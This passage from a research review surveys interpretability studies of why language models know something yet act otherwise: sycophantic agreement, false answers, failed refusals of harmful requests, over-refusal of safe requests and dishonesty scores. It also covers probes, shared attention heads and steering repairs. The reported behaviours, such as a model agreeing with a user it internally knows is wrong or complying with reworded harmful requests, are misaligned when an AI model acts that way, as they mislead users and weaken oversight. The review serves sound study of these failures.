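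The researchers also trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work. Its average dishonesty score in one set of uninterrupted tasks fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ablating the vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. Adding content to the reportable states can therefore change behaviour, but this doesn't show that the missing content caused the original dishonesty. The lens also only has vectors for concepts that fit into a single token, so a concept it doesn't show may still be reportable.

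The candidates in the table can be combined. For example, a proxy reward might train a model to divert retrieval towards whatever the user has said. The proxy account is about training, while the others are about computation. To show that one of these computational mechanisms is the same across all four gaps in the strongest sense, researchers would also have to find the same components at work in each gap.

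| Candidate | Harm | Truth | Sycophantic agreement | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late override | Refusal leads, then loses to compliance | The true answer leads, then loses to a false one | The right answer leads, then loses to the user's | Declining leads, then loses to answering |
| Misplaced threshold | The margin for refusing is higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones | Output scores already rank true answers above false ones | The margin for agreeing is higher when the user is right | The margin for declining is higher when the model lacks the fact |
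| Diverted retrieval | Context keeps signs of danger from reaching the reply | Context draws attention from the true answer before any answer leads | Blocking the opinion early restores the right answer | Context keeps signs of unfamiliarity from reaching the reply |
| Proxy reward | The gap grows when training rewards replies that merely look helpful | The gap grows when training rewards plausible falsehoods | The gap grows when raters reward agreement | The gap grows when scoring favours guesses over "I don't know" |
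| Information not reportable | A probe detects harm, but the reportable states contain no sign of it | A probe finds the true answer, which becomes reportable only under another prompt | A probe detects the user's error, but the reportable states do not contain it | A probe detects that the fact is missing, but the reportable states contain no doubt |

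## Do the four gaps use the same attention heads and directions?

No one seems to have tested whether all four gaps share the same components. Researchers have compared sycophancy with judgements of truth in some detail, and refusals of harmful requests with refusals of unanswerable ones. They have studied the other pairs much less.

### Heads that sycophancy and truth judgements share

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) makes the strongest claim for shared components. It argues that the same small set of attention heads carries a signal that a statement is wrong, both when a model judges a claim on its own and when a user presses the model to agree. The paper is a single-author preprint covering twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

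Pandey ranked each model's heads twice, using trivia questions. For sycophancy, the user stated an answer and asked "Am I correct?", once with a wrong answer and once with the right one. For what the paper calls factual lying, the model had to say whether a statement was true or false, and each statement had a false and a true version. The model is only judging what it reads in these prompts, so "lying" is a misleading name. The two rankings used different questions, so a head couldn't rank highly in both just by responding to a particular person or place.

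A head's importance is the size of the change in what it adds to the residual stream at the end of the prompt:

importance = ‖W(v_wrong − v_right)‖,

where v_wrong and v_right are the head's average outputs for the two versions, and W is the matrix that converts them into a contribution to the residual stream.

Pandey then compared the top √N heads in each of the two rankings, rounding up, where N is the number of heads in the model. Pandey chose this length because two random lists of that length would share about one head. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so each list has 15, and 13 heads appear on both. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, to 87% in Gemma-2-2B, with a median of 67%.

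The same heads could still pass information along different routes in the two tasks. Pandey checked this with path patching, which replaces the signal on a single connection, such as from one head to a later one, and measures the effect on the answer. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections on sycophancy correlated at 0.993 with their effects on truth judgements. When Pandey added a third task, in which the prompt told the model to lie, the correlations ranged from 0.973 to 0.996. The results for Phi-4 were similar.

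The overlap varies more between models under a different ranking. The importance score measures how much a head's output changes, not how much that change affects the answer. When Pandey patched heads one at a time and ranked them by their effect on the answer, Gemma-2-2B still shared 10 of its top 15 heads and Qwen2.5-1.5B shared 11. Llama-3.1-8B shared only 3, which is more than expected by chance but a much smaller share than the 21 of 32 it shared under the importance score.

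### Do the shared heads explain agreement?

Chen and colleagues suspect that these heads track truthfulness and not the user's opinion. If so, Pandey's contrast could explain why. The user states an opinion in both versions of the sycophancy prompt, so a head that carries only the user's choice adds much the same thing each time. The subtraction removes that shared part and leaves whatever differs between a wrong claim and a right one.

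Pandey's own controls support this reading. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap stayed at 13 of 15 heads when Pandey replaced the true/false task with another factual task that required judging correctness. It fell to 5 of 15 when the task didn't require this. Pandey presents this as evidence that the heads detect correctness. Chen and colleagues would presumably agree, but they and Pandey differ over whether those heads explain why a model gives in.

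The contrast also pools all the prompts with a wrong claim, regardless of how the model replied. Gemma-2-2B agreed with wrong users only 28% of the time, so it probably disagreed in most of the runs behind its ranking. An error signal averaged over all these runs doesn't show that the signal was present in the runs where the model agreed, which are the runs the paper's title makes a claim about.

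Pandey did separate the two outcomes, using the logit lens. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the runs that ended in agreement and those that ended in disagreement were furthest apart before the final layer. Pandey interprets this as a correct judgement that a later step overrides. But a wide gap in the middle of the network means that the runs that ended in agreement were already much closer to it than the others were. An override would require those same runs to favour disagreement at some earlier layer, which a difference between the two groups can't show. In Llama-3.1-70B the gap was widest at the final layer, so even on Pandey's interpretation there was no sign of a discrete late override.

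### Removing the shared heads

In Gemma-2-2B, setting the output of the shared heads to zero raised agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy on true/false statements (69% to 70%). Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. The model can evidently judge a bare statement without them, but it relies on them to avoid agreeing with a user who states the same kind of falsehood.

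Other models responded differently.

| Model | What Pandey did to the shared heads | Agreement with wrong users before | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | Set their output to zero | 28% | +53 |
| Qwen3-8B | Set their output to zero | 100% | −61 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Replaced their output with its average | 39% | +3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Replaced their output with its average | 3.5% | +3 |

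Removing the heads made Qwen3-8B disagree with the user more often, which shouldn't happen if those heads carried a warning that the user is wrong. Pandey suggests that whether removal raises or lowers agreement depends on how inclined the model already was to agree. Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong claim before the intervention, so its rate couldn't rise, but that doesn't explain why it fell so far. Its accuracy on true/false statements was 50% both before and after. If half the statements were true, that is no better than guessing, so the unchanged accuracy doesn't show whether the model's knowledge survived.

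The shared heads don't seem to be necessary at 70 billion parameters, since the changes in both large Llama models were too small to distinguish from chance. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, because the 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B are only about 1% of the total and other components may do the same work. However, removing the sycophancy direction from the whole residual stream raised agreement by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B. Patching in the shared heads' outputs from runs with a correct user also closed about 13% of the difference between those runs and runs with an incorrect user, while patching random heads closed almost none of it. The shared heads can therefore influence the answer in these models, but most of the difference must come from elsewhere.

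### What survives further training

Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training, so comparing the two helps test the effect of post-training. The newer version's sycophancy rate was 3.5%, compared with 39% for the older one. The lists of attention heads for sycophancy and truth judgements shared 57 of 72 heads in the older version and 51 of 72 in the newer one. Pandey concludes that the new training suppressed the behaviour and left the circuit in place. However, these counts measure the overlap within each version and don't show how many of the 51 heads were among the original 57.

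A more controlled experiment gives similar evidence. Pandey trained two small models to prefer replies that correct a mistaken user, using 1,000 pairs of better and worse replies. The sycophancy rate fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained on the sycophancy prompts still recognised false statements about as well as before; its AUROC changed by less than 0.03.

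Pandey sees the intact circuit as a possible weakness because a prompt might restore the old behaviour. If the heads track truth, the intact circuit has a less worrying explanation. A model has to recognise a mistake to correct it, so training it to correct users should not remove that ability.

### Truth probes that miss sycophantic answers

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared directions instead of heads, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and whether an action is wrong. A probe trained on any one kind generally distinguished true from false statements in the others. The probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

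To collect sycophantic answers, the researchers first asked the model science and maths questions with no opinion in the prompt and recorded its answers. They then added a short biography of an expert who stated an answer. Each pair has one case where the expert named the model's original answer and the model repeated it, and one where the expert named a different option and the model switched to it. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart just by detecting agreement.

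Truth probes had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these replies, close to guessing, while a probe trained on the sycophantic replies scored above 0.95. The model's internal states therefore differ between repeating its own answer and abandoning it, but not along the directions that separate true statements from false ones. These states are averages over the reply, so the difference may appear only once the model has begun to write its answer.

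Probes also failed on a dataset whose prompts told the model to pretend to be dishonest. True statements broke that instruction, so the researchers labelled them as lies. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance. It had presumably learned something about literal truth with the labels reversed.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did well on each one, so a general direction exists even though training on a single dataset doesn't find it. They also extracted directions that worked in one domain and were near chance in the rest. They conclude that models encode truth along many directions, some general and some specific, and that a probe trained on one dataset picks up a mixture of both.

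Post-training seems to make a model's representation of sycophancy less like its representations of other kinds of truth. Probes trained on ordinary statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. The alignment of the probes shifted similarly in two Qwen models. That result is less robust because it appeared only with stronger regularisation, which keeps a probe's weights small. Ying and colleagues suggest that the shift could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, though both changes could also be separate effects of the same training.

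They also tested whether the directions affect answers, using Llama 8B and 1,024 factual questions. They added each direction to the model's states and measured how much this changed the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05 and 0.93, and they mostly changed the model's confidence on questions it already got right. The test also favours directions learned from factual statements, since the general direction mixes in variation related to sycophancy, and it doesn't show which direction would make a model less sycophantic.

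### Measuring whether two probes agree

Researchers usually compare directions by their cosine similarity, which Ying and colleagues found to be a poor guide to whether a probe will work on new data. They used a version weighted by the covariance of the test data:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb),

where a and b are the probes' weight vectors and Σ records how much the internal states vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together.

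Suppose that a = (1, 2) and b = (1, −2). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, so they seem to point in largely opposite directions. But if the states have a variance of 100 along one dimension and only 1 along the other, with no correlation between them, the weighted cosine is

(100 − 4)/(100 + 4) = 0.92.

The two probes differ only along a dimension in which the states hardly vary, so they rank nearly every case the same way. The weighted cosine is the correlation between their scores on the same data.

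Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Llama-3.3-70B's states have 8,192 dimensions but vary mostly along fewer than 100, so thousands of nearly constant dimensions can dominate the ordinary cosine. The near-perfect fit is partly expected, because a probe trained on a dataset ranks that dataset almost perfectly, and any other probe whose scores correlate with that probe's scores must do well there too.

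An ordinary cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that two signals are separate. For harmfulness and refusal, Zhao and colleagues' steering experiments are better evidence of separation than the low cosine they report.

### One head, two directions

An attention head can matter in two tasks and produce a different output in each, so Pandey's finding of shared heads and Ying and colleagues' finding of failed transfer can both be correct. In this invented example, each pair of numbers is the change in a head's output along two dimensions.

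| | Change from a right user claim to a wrong one | Change from a true statement to a false one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head A | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Head B | (0.2, 0) | (0, 0.2) |

Pandey's importance score uses only the length of the change, which is 3 for head A and 0.2 for head B in both tasks. The heads therefore rank the same in both, and head A counts as shared. But a probe that learned the direction (0, 1) from true and false statements gives the same score to right and wrong user claims, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. A probe trained on both tasks could learn (1, 1), which gives a change of 3 in either task. The same model can therefore have shared heads, a probe that fails to transfer, and a direction that works for both tasks.

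Real heads fall between perfect agreement and this extreme. Pandey compared what the 20 most important heads write in the two tasks, and the average cosine ranged from 0.43 in Qwen3-8B to 0.81 in Gemma-2-2B. Matters of taste come closer to the invented example. For contested claims, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads ranked highly, but the direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual correctness. Silencing the shared heads changed agreement about such claims only slightly, increasing it in some models and decreasing it in others. Shapira and colleagues also warn that components associated with two behaviours need not support them in the same way.

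The papers also disagree about probes, and this example doesn't resolve that disagreement. Pandey's probes, trained on the sycophancy prompts, had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on true and false statements in three models, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Ying and colleagues' sycophancy probe scored about 0.60 on definitions. Pandey argues that ordinary probes pick up task-specific details, whereas a direction computed from average differences keeps only what the tasks share. But according to the paper's appendix, the higher scores also came from an ordinary probe, a logistic regression on the residual stream, so this argument doesn't explain the difference in scores.

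A simpler explanation is that the probes detect different things. Pandey's probe is applied at the end of the prompt, before the model replies, and detects whether the user's claim is wrong. The claim is itself a true or false statement, which may explain why the probe also works on other statements. Ying and colleagues' probe is applied to the reply and detects whether the model has abandoned its own answer. A model could represent the user's claim as false while reading it but no longer do so while answering. Running both probes on the same conversations would test this.

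Neither paper tests whether sycophancy is connected to unprompted false answers, such as a model writing "BMW" when its internal states rank Volvo higher. Pandey's models judge statements or lie on instruction. The overlap with instructed lying was lower, between 25% and 74% in seven models.

### Refusing from danger and from ignorance

No study seems to have compared the directions for harmfulness, truth and uncertainty in one model. The nearest comparison concerns two kinds of refusal.

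Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four prompts. A set might include a request for the phone number of a fictional person, which the model can't know, and one for the number of a real person, whose privacy it should protect. Each of these is paired with a nearly identical prompt that the model can properly answer. Subtracting the model's average state on the answerable prompts from its average state on the refused ones gives a direction for each kind of refusal.

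The researchers compared these directions in chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and in copies they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. At the layer where the directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.75, each has a component of 0.94 along the line midway between them and 0.35 perpendicular to it. The shared part is therefore large, but each kind of refusal also has a part of its own.

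The overlap between safety refusals and refusals from ignorance is uneven. A classifier trained on safety refusals was right about 80% to 86% of the time on refusals from ignorance, but one trained on refusals from ignorance was right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds separated most clearly in the last layers. Under the logit lens, the shared direction promotes words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separates words about law and privacy from words about what information is available. Son and colleagues propose that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

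This result is little evidence about what happens when a model fails to refuse. The researchers kept only the sets on which all six models refused both requests they should refuse and answered the other two, so the data contain no knowledge–behaviour gaps. They also read the states at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that the states mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Models could recognise danger and ignorance in separate ways and still decline in the same way. The result does suggest that the two gaps could involve the same refusal step, since either signal might fail to trigger it.

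Some evidence suggests that models also use different directions to recognise an invented name and to refuse. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports cosines of only 0.12 to 0.20 between a direction that detects hallucination and one that produces refusal, in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The cosine between harmfulness and refusal is similarly low. But the hallucination and harmfulness directions may still differ from each other, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions can both be nearly perpendicular to a third and to one another.

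Refusals don't always share a direction either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of about 0.10 between the directions for refusing harmful and harmless requests, far below Son and colleagues' figures. The direction for harmless requests was also less stable, and one estimate of it used only 32 refusals. Son and colleagues matched the topic and wording of their prompts, so the choice of prompts may explain some of the difference.

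Evidence that harm and truth share heads or directions is more indirect. Ying and colleagues' probes transferred between moral verdicts and other kinds of statement, but the probes detected whether a verdict such as "This is wrong" was correct, not whether the action was harmful. Claude 3.5 Haiku's errors under harm pressure link the two gaps, but through interference between signals rather than a shared signal.

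### Tests that span three gaps

*H-Neurons* (2025) looks for shared components among neurons, the individual units in a model's feed-forward blocks. It starts from neurons whose activity predicts hallucination and proposes that they encode over-compliance, a general tendency to go along with the prompt. To test this, it scales the neurons' activity up and down and measures whether the model accepts false premises, relies on misleading context, gives in to a user's incorrect feedback, or follows harmful instructions. The experiment therefore tests the same neurons on uncertainty, agreement and harm. But even a clear effect on every behaviour would show only that these neurons can influence it, not that each gap normally originates in them.

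A later re-examination, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), confirmed that such neurons predict hallucination and that suppressing them changes accuracy more than suppressing random neurons does. But it did not confirm that these particular neurons are special. The probe used to select them keeps as few neurons as possible, so when several carry nearly the same information, it tends to keep one and drop the others. No neuron was selected on all three question-answering datasets tested. If hallucination alone doesn't have one fixed set of neurons, a set chosen on one dataset can't be the only source of all four gaps.

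In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) also studied three of the gaps within one model, Gemma 2 2B. They grouped its sparse-autoencoder features into 270 clusters and compared the clusters' activity in good and bad replies. Sycophancy and failures to refuse mostly involved clusters related to the control of behaviour. The researchers classify hallucination separately, as a failure to select or coordinate factual information.

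Even within the hallucination gap, the same component can accompany opposite outcomes. A cluster for identifying countries was more active in false answers than in true ones on a test of common misconceptions, but more active in true answers on a test of plain factual questions.

The grouping of sycophancy with failed refusals is the closest thing to evidence that harm and agreement share a mechanism, but the categories are broad, so two behaviours can both involve "control" clusters without involving the same ones. The researchers also estimated the links between clusters from activity during the answer, and a refusal contains very different text from a set of harmful instructions. Some of the difference they found may therefore reflect what the model was writing rather than what caused it to comply.

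## Does closing one gap close the others?

Shared heads and similar directions are only indirect evidence of a shared mechanism. Repairs are a more direct test. If a single fault causes two gaps, correcting it should narrow both, even when researchers meant to fix only one.

A repair can also affect several gaps without correcting a shared fault. Training a model to say "no" more often would make it refuse more harmful requests and contradict more mistaken users, but also refuse more harmless requests and contradict more users who are right. Conversely, a repair that acts on a late step, such as the choice to refuse, might leave the other gaps unchanged even if all the gaps begin with the same earlier fault. The best evidence for a shared fault would be a repair that narrows several gaps without changing correct behaviour.

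Repairs also help test whether a probe has found a signal that controls the behaviour, though a repair may fail simply because the method was too weak.

### Trying to correct missed medical hazards

*Interpretability without actionability* compared several repairs on one task. Two models read 400 patient messages and case descriptions and judged whether each required action. Of these, 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of the 144 (45.1%), although the probe detected hazards with an AUROC of 0.982. The other model, Steerling-8B, caught 51. It passes part of its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, whose strengths a researcher can set by hand.

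In Steerling, the researchers adjusted the 20 concepts most closely associated with each kind of hazard. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder and set its top 20 hazard features to their average level across the cases where Qwen had caught the hazard. They also subtracted Qwen's average state for missed hazards from its average state for caught ones and added the resulting direction at layer 22 or 23. The researchers count the two layers as separate methods, but the operation is nearly the same. The Steerling figures below cover only the 132 hazards that a physician wrote.

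| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling: suppress hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: set hazard concepts to high but normal levels | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: fix autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: add direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
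| Qwen: add direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: add direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: add direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Adjusting hazard concepts in Steerling did no better than adjusting random ones, and it lost more hazard detections than it gained. Adjusting the autoencoder features had no effect, but neither did adjusting random features, so this intervention may have been too weak to test anything. The paper's explanation for the lack of effect is that later layers compensated for the change.

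The direction worked better at high strength, with a net gain of 15 detected hazards at layer 23, but 60 of the 79 misses remained. It probably did more than disturb the model, because at strength 5 it gained 10 detections on balance, while a random direction lost 6. The researchers computed the direction from the same cases they tried to correct. They counted lost detections as harm but did not count new false alarms among the 256 benign cases.

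The paper's 53-point gap compares an AUROC with a detection rate, which are different measures. The gap is 26 points when measured by accuracy, which can be calculated for both the probe and Qwen's replies. Across the 400 cases, the probe's accuracy was 96.3% and the replies' was 70.3%.

Even that figure may overstate how well Qwen represented the hazards. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages. A classifier that used only the source of the text would classify about 80% of the cases correctly, with an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe already scored 0.964 at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, so it may rely partly on style and vocabulary. Those cues would be easy to detect but would not help correct the model's behaviour.

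The detection rate is uncertain too. The researchers counted a hazard as caught if the reply contained phrases such as "call your doctor", so they missed replies that advised contacting the patient's healthcare provider. A better list of phrases raised Qwen's detection rate to 72.9%. So about 40 of the 79 misses may have been adequate replies in different words, and the direction separating missed from caught cases may partly encode wording. The study also didn't try a correction like the single threshold that fixed many of the small Qwen model's logic answers. Such a threshold would be harder to apply to free text.

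### Training harmfulness and refusal to rise together

The clinical study left the models' weights unchanged. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, instead fine-tuned models so that recognising harm would reliably lead to refusal. They used the two directions that Zhao and colleagues had separated, and measured how active each one is:

p_harm = cos(h_inst, v_harm),  p_ref = cos(h_post, v_ref).

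Here v_harm and v_ref are the harmfulness and refusal directions, h_inst is the model's state at the last token of the instruction, and h_post is its state at the formatting text that follows. On harmful requests, training minimises

max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref),

and on harmless ones

max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref).

Suppose a model recognises a harmful request but isn't about to refuse it, with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1. The first term is then zero and the second is 0.4, so training raises only the refusal signal. The two numbers become coupled because training raises both on harmful requests and lowers both on harmless ones, not because the formula links them directly.

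Chua and colleagues applied similar penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply. They had found that a model could show little sign of recognising a disguised harmful request while reading it, but clear signs of it while writing the harmful answer. They also trained the model to write refusals and penalised changes in its replies to harmless requests.

The table shows results for four models. The compliance score runs from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance) and is a language model's rating of replies to harmful requests reworded to get around safety training. The other columns show how often the models refused safe requests from two test sets.

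| Model | Compliance score | Refused safe requests (XSTest) | Refused safe requests (CoCoNot) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

Compliance fell sharply in every model. Over-refusal mostly fell in the two smaller models, but the repair increased it in both larger ones.

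Ordinary training on refusals explains part of the improvement. On three of the four sets of reworded requests, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's compliance score from 0.492 to 0.180, but the model then refused 23.9% of the safe XSTest requests. Adding the penalty for changed replies cut these refusals to 6.5% but raised the compliance score to 0.233. Adding the coupling terms improved both figures, to 3.5% and 0.120, so they seem to help the model refuse more selectively. But no version of the training raised the refusal signal alone, so it's unclear from this comparison how much the harmfulness direction contributes.

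Coupling needs a harm signal to work with. One kind of reworded harmful request produced internal states much like those for harmless requests, and for this kind the compliance score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen2.5-7B. We would expect this if coupling connects an existing harm signal to the model's behavior but can't create a signal that is missing.

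Chua and colleagues' other tests covered general knowledge, maths, coding, following instructions and conversation, but not truthfulness or sycophancy. The training may also have worked against any transfer, because the penalty for changing harmless replies had ten times the weight of the other terms in the objective, and most questions that come with a user's mistaken opinion are harmless. So if they had tested sycophancy and found no change, that would have been weak evidence that it has a separate cause.

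### Is there a direction for giving in?

A similar repair for sycophancy would need a signal to strengthen or weaken. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for one in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The models answered trivia questions, then the user objected in one of four ways, such as asking "Are you sure?" or saying that the answer was upsetting. When the first answer was correct, Qwen switched to a wrong one 41.8% of the time and Llama 43.1%.

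The researchers read the models' states just before the second reply. For each question on which a model sometimes gave in and sometimes stood firm, they took the difference between its average states in the two cases, then averaged these differences to get a direction. The direction's AUROC on the data used to compute it was 0.81 in an early Qwen sample and 0.71 in Llama. On questions they had left out, the best layer scored 0.582 in Qwen and 0.548 in Llama, below the 0.70 they had set in advance as the minimum for a usable direction. Qwen's score was barely above the range they got from shuffled labels, and Llama's was within it.

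The same method perfectly distinguished prompts with an objection from prompts without one. This is an easy control because an objection adds at least a sentence to the prompt, so it doesn't show that the method would find a subtler direction. The models always chose their most likely next token, so the prompt fully determined each reply. Their internal states must therefore have differed between giving in and standing firm, even if no usable direction separated the two at that token. Genadi and colleagues' near-perfect probes don't contradict this result, because they could draw on the text of the reply.

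Aamir and Bin Adil didn't try steering with the direction, because they had planned a causal test only if a direction passed, and this one didn't. Their other results suggest that a repair for sycophancy might not transfer even from one model to another. "Are you sure?" was the most effective objection for Qwen, changing 49.7% of its correct answers to wrong ones, while the emotional appeal changed 37.7%. In Llama, the emotional appeal changed 52.4% and "Are you sure?" changed 37.8%.

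### Less agreement with true statements too

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) took a direction that reduced agreement in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and checked what else it changed. Buchan computed the direction by subtracting the model's average state before agreeing with a user from its average state before disagreeing.

Buchan then had the user take each side of 25 topics in separate conversations, for example by saying in one that the Earth is flat and in another that it is round. A model that agrees with both is probably following the user. Testing only one side can be misleading. Llama agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it usually disagreed with the opposite claim, so it seems to have had a stable preference for books.

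Steering reduced Llama's agreement by 89% on topics where it had agreed with both sides, and by 14% on correct statements about settled facts. The starting rates were similar (93% and 96%). Under a neutral prompt, agreement with the correct statements fell from 100% to 70%, even at half the steering strength.

Llama's internal states differed between the two kinds of agreement, but the steering direction overlapped about equally with both, so this form of steering couldn't use the difference. A narrower intervention might do better. When Genadi and colleagues steered a few attention heads, their models gave in less often and could still correct their own mistakes.

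Most of the topics on which Llama agreed with both sides were matters of taste, such as cats versus dogs. These topics have no right answer for Llama to abandon, so these cases aren't sycophantic agreement in the strict sense. The pattern also depended on a prompt that cast the model as a friend having a casual conversation.

### Repairs that affect more than one gap

Steering against agreement made the model less truthful, because it became less willing to endorse facts it had previously accepted. If sycophancy and false answers had one cause and the steering had corrected it, the model should have been at least as truthful as before. More likely, the steering direction encodes a general tendency to say no, in which case the result provides little evidence about whether the two gaps share a cause.

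Buchan cites Li and colleagues (2026), who found that steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy also changed how often models complied with reworded harmful requests. The size of the effect depended on how closely the vector aligned with the refusal direction. This connects the sycophancy and harm gaps, but a general tendency to say no could also explain it.

In other cases, closing one gap might widen another. Anthropic restored Claude 3.5 Haiku's correct answers under harm pressure by steering against a feature linked to refusal. The same steering could make the model more willing to help a user who has announced a harmful plan.

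Fixing one behaviour also doesn't necessarily change the components it shares with another. Pandey found that sycophancy and truth judgements still shared many attention heads after training had reduced sycophancy.

A better test would apply one narrow repair and measure all four gaps and the correct behaviours that resemble them. It would include harmful and harmless requests, users who are right and users who are wrong, and questions the model can and can't answer. None of the repair studies described here measured all of these.

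### Does reasoning before acting help?

Reasoning could in principle narrow several gaps at once, because it puts information into text that the model can use at every later step. Two studies of how models choose actions are relevant here, though neither measures the four gaps directly.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, find its way through a small grid. It had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal, and every prompt showed the whole map. Probes estimated the model's belief q, a probability for each possible state of the game. From the model's choices, the researchers inferred the value g that it places on each state. The belief–action gap for a chosen action a is

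R = max_a′ E_q[g(state after a′)] − E_q[g(state after a)],

where E_q is the average under the belief q and a′ ranges over the possible actions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe gives an 80% chance that the model is in one cell and a 20% chance that it is in another. Moving left is worth 5 from the first cell and 0 from the second, or 4 on average. Moving right is worth 2 from the first and 7 from the second, or 3 on average. If the model moves right, the gap is 4 − 3 = 1. The gap measures whether an action fits the decoded belief, which may be wrong.

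The average gap fell from 0.467 when the researchers forced an action before any reasoning to 0.268 after reasoning. But on states that the probes hadn't seen in training, they identified the exact location less often after reasoning (13.1% of the time) than before (34.8%). The smaller gap therefore doesn't seem to come from the model estimating its location more precisely. The model may no longer need its exact location by the end, since its preferred action had typically settled about halfway through the reasoning.

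Some of the narrowing may come from how the gap was measured. The researchers inferred the values from the model's actions, separately before and after reasoning. Those values correctly predicted 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing. Values that fit the actions better tend to make the gap look smaller.

Experiments on the reasoning text give better evidence that reasoning controls the action. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another. The model gave the action associated with the borrowed reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the action it had originally chosen for that prompt 13% to 17%. But adding a direction associated with a target action to the model's internal states produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction.

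But the text can lead the model to a worse action as easily as to a better one. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model almost always switched unless it was very confident in its first choice. This resembles sycophancy, except that the claim appears in the model's own reasoning. The model can also switch to a worse action without getting the facts wrong. In 66 of 161 switches from a best action to a worse one, it still answered all six questions about its current state correctly.

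Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied a similar gap in games. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent with a fixed strategy. A linear probe estimated how often the opponent would play each action. In about 95% of games, the best response to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play.

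The models may have had a belief about the opponent but not calculated the best response to it. The decoded belief may be little more than a count of the opponent's past moves, since a linear predictor that used only the information in the prompt was nearly as accurate as the probe. The researchers found the best response by combining this estimate with the payoffs, which the models may not have done. In the paper's sample prompt, one action has the higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so choosing the other wouldn't be a failure to use a belief about the opponent. The models also tended to favour a particular action letter, much as the small Qwen model favoured YES.

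Sobotka and colleagues also put the decoded beliefs into the prompt. This changed the models' choices considerably but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. If the models fail to work out which action has the higher payoff, stating the belief won't solve the problem.
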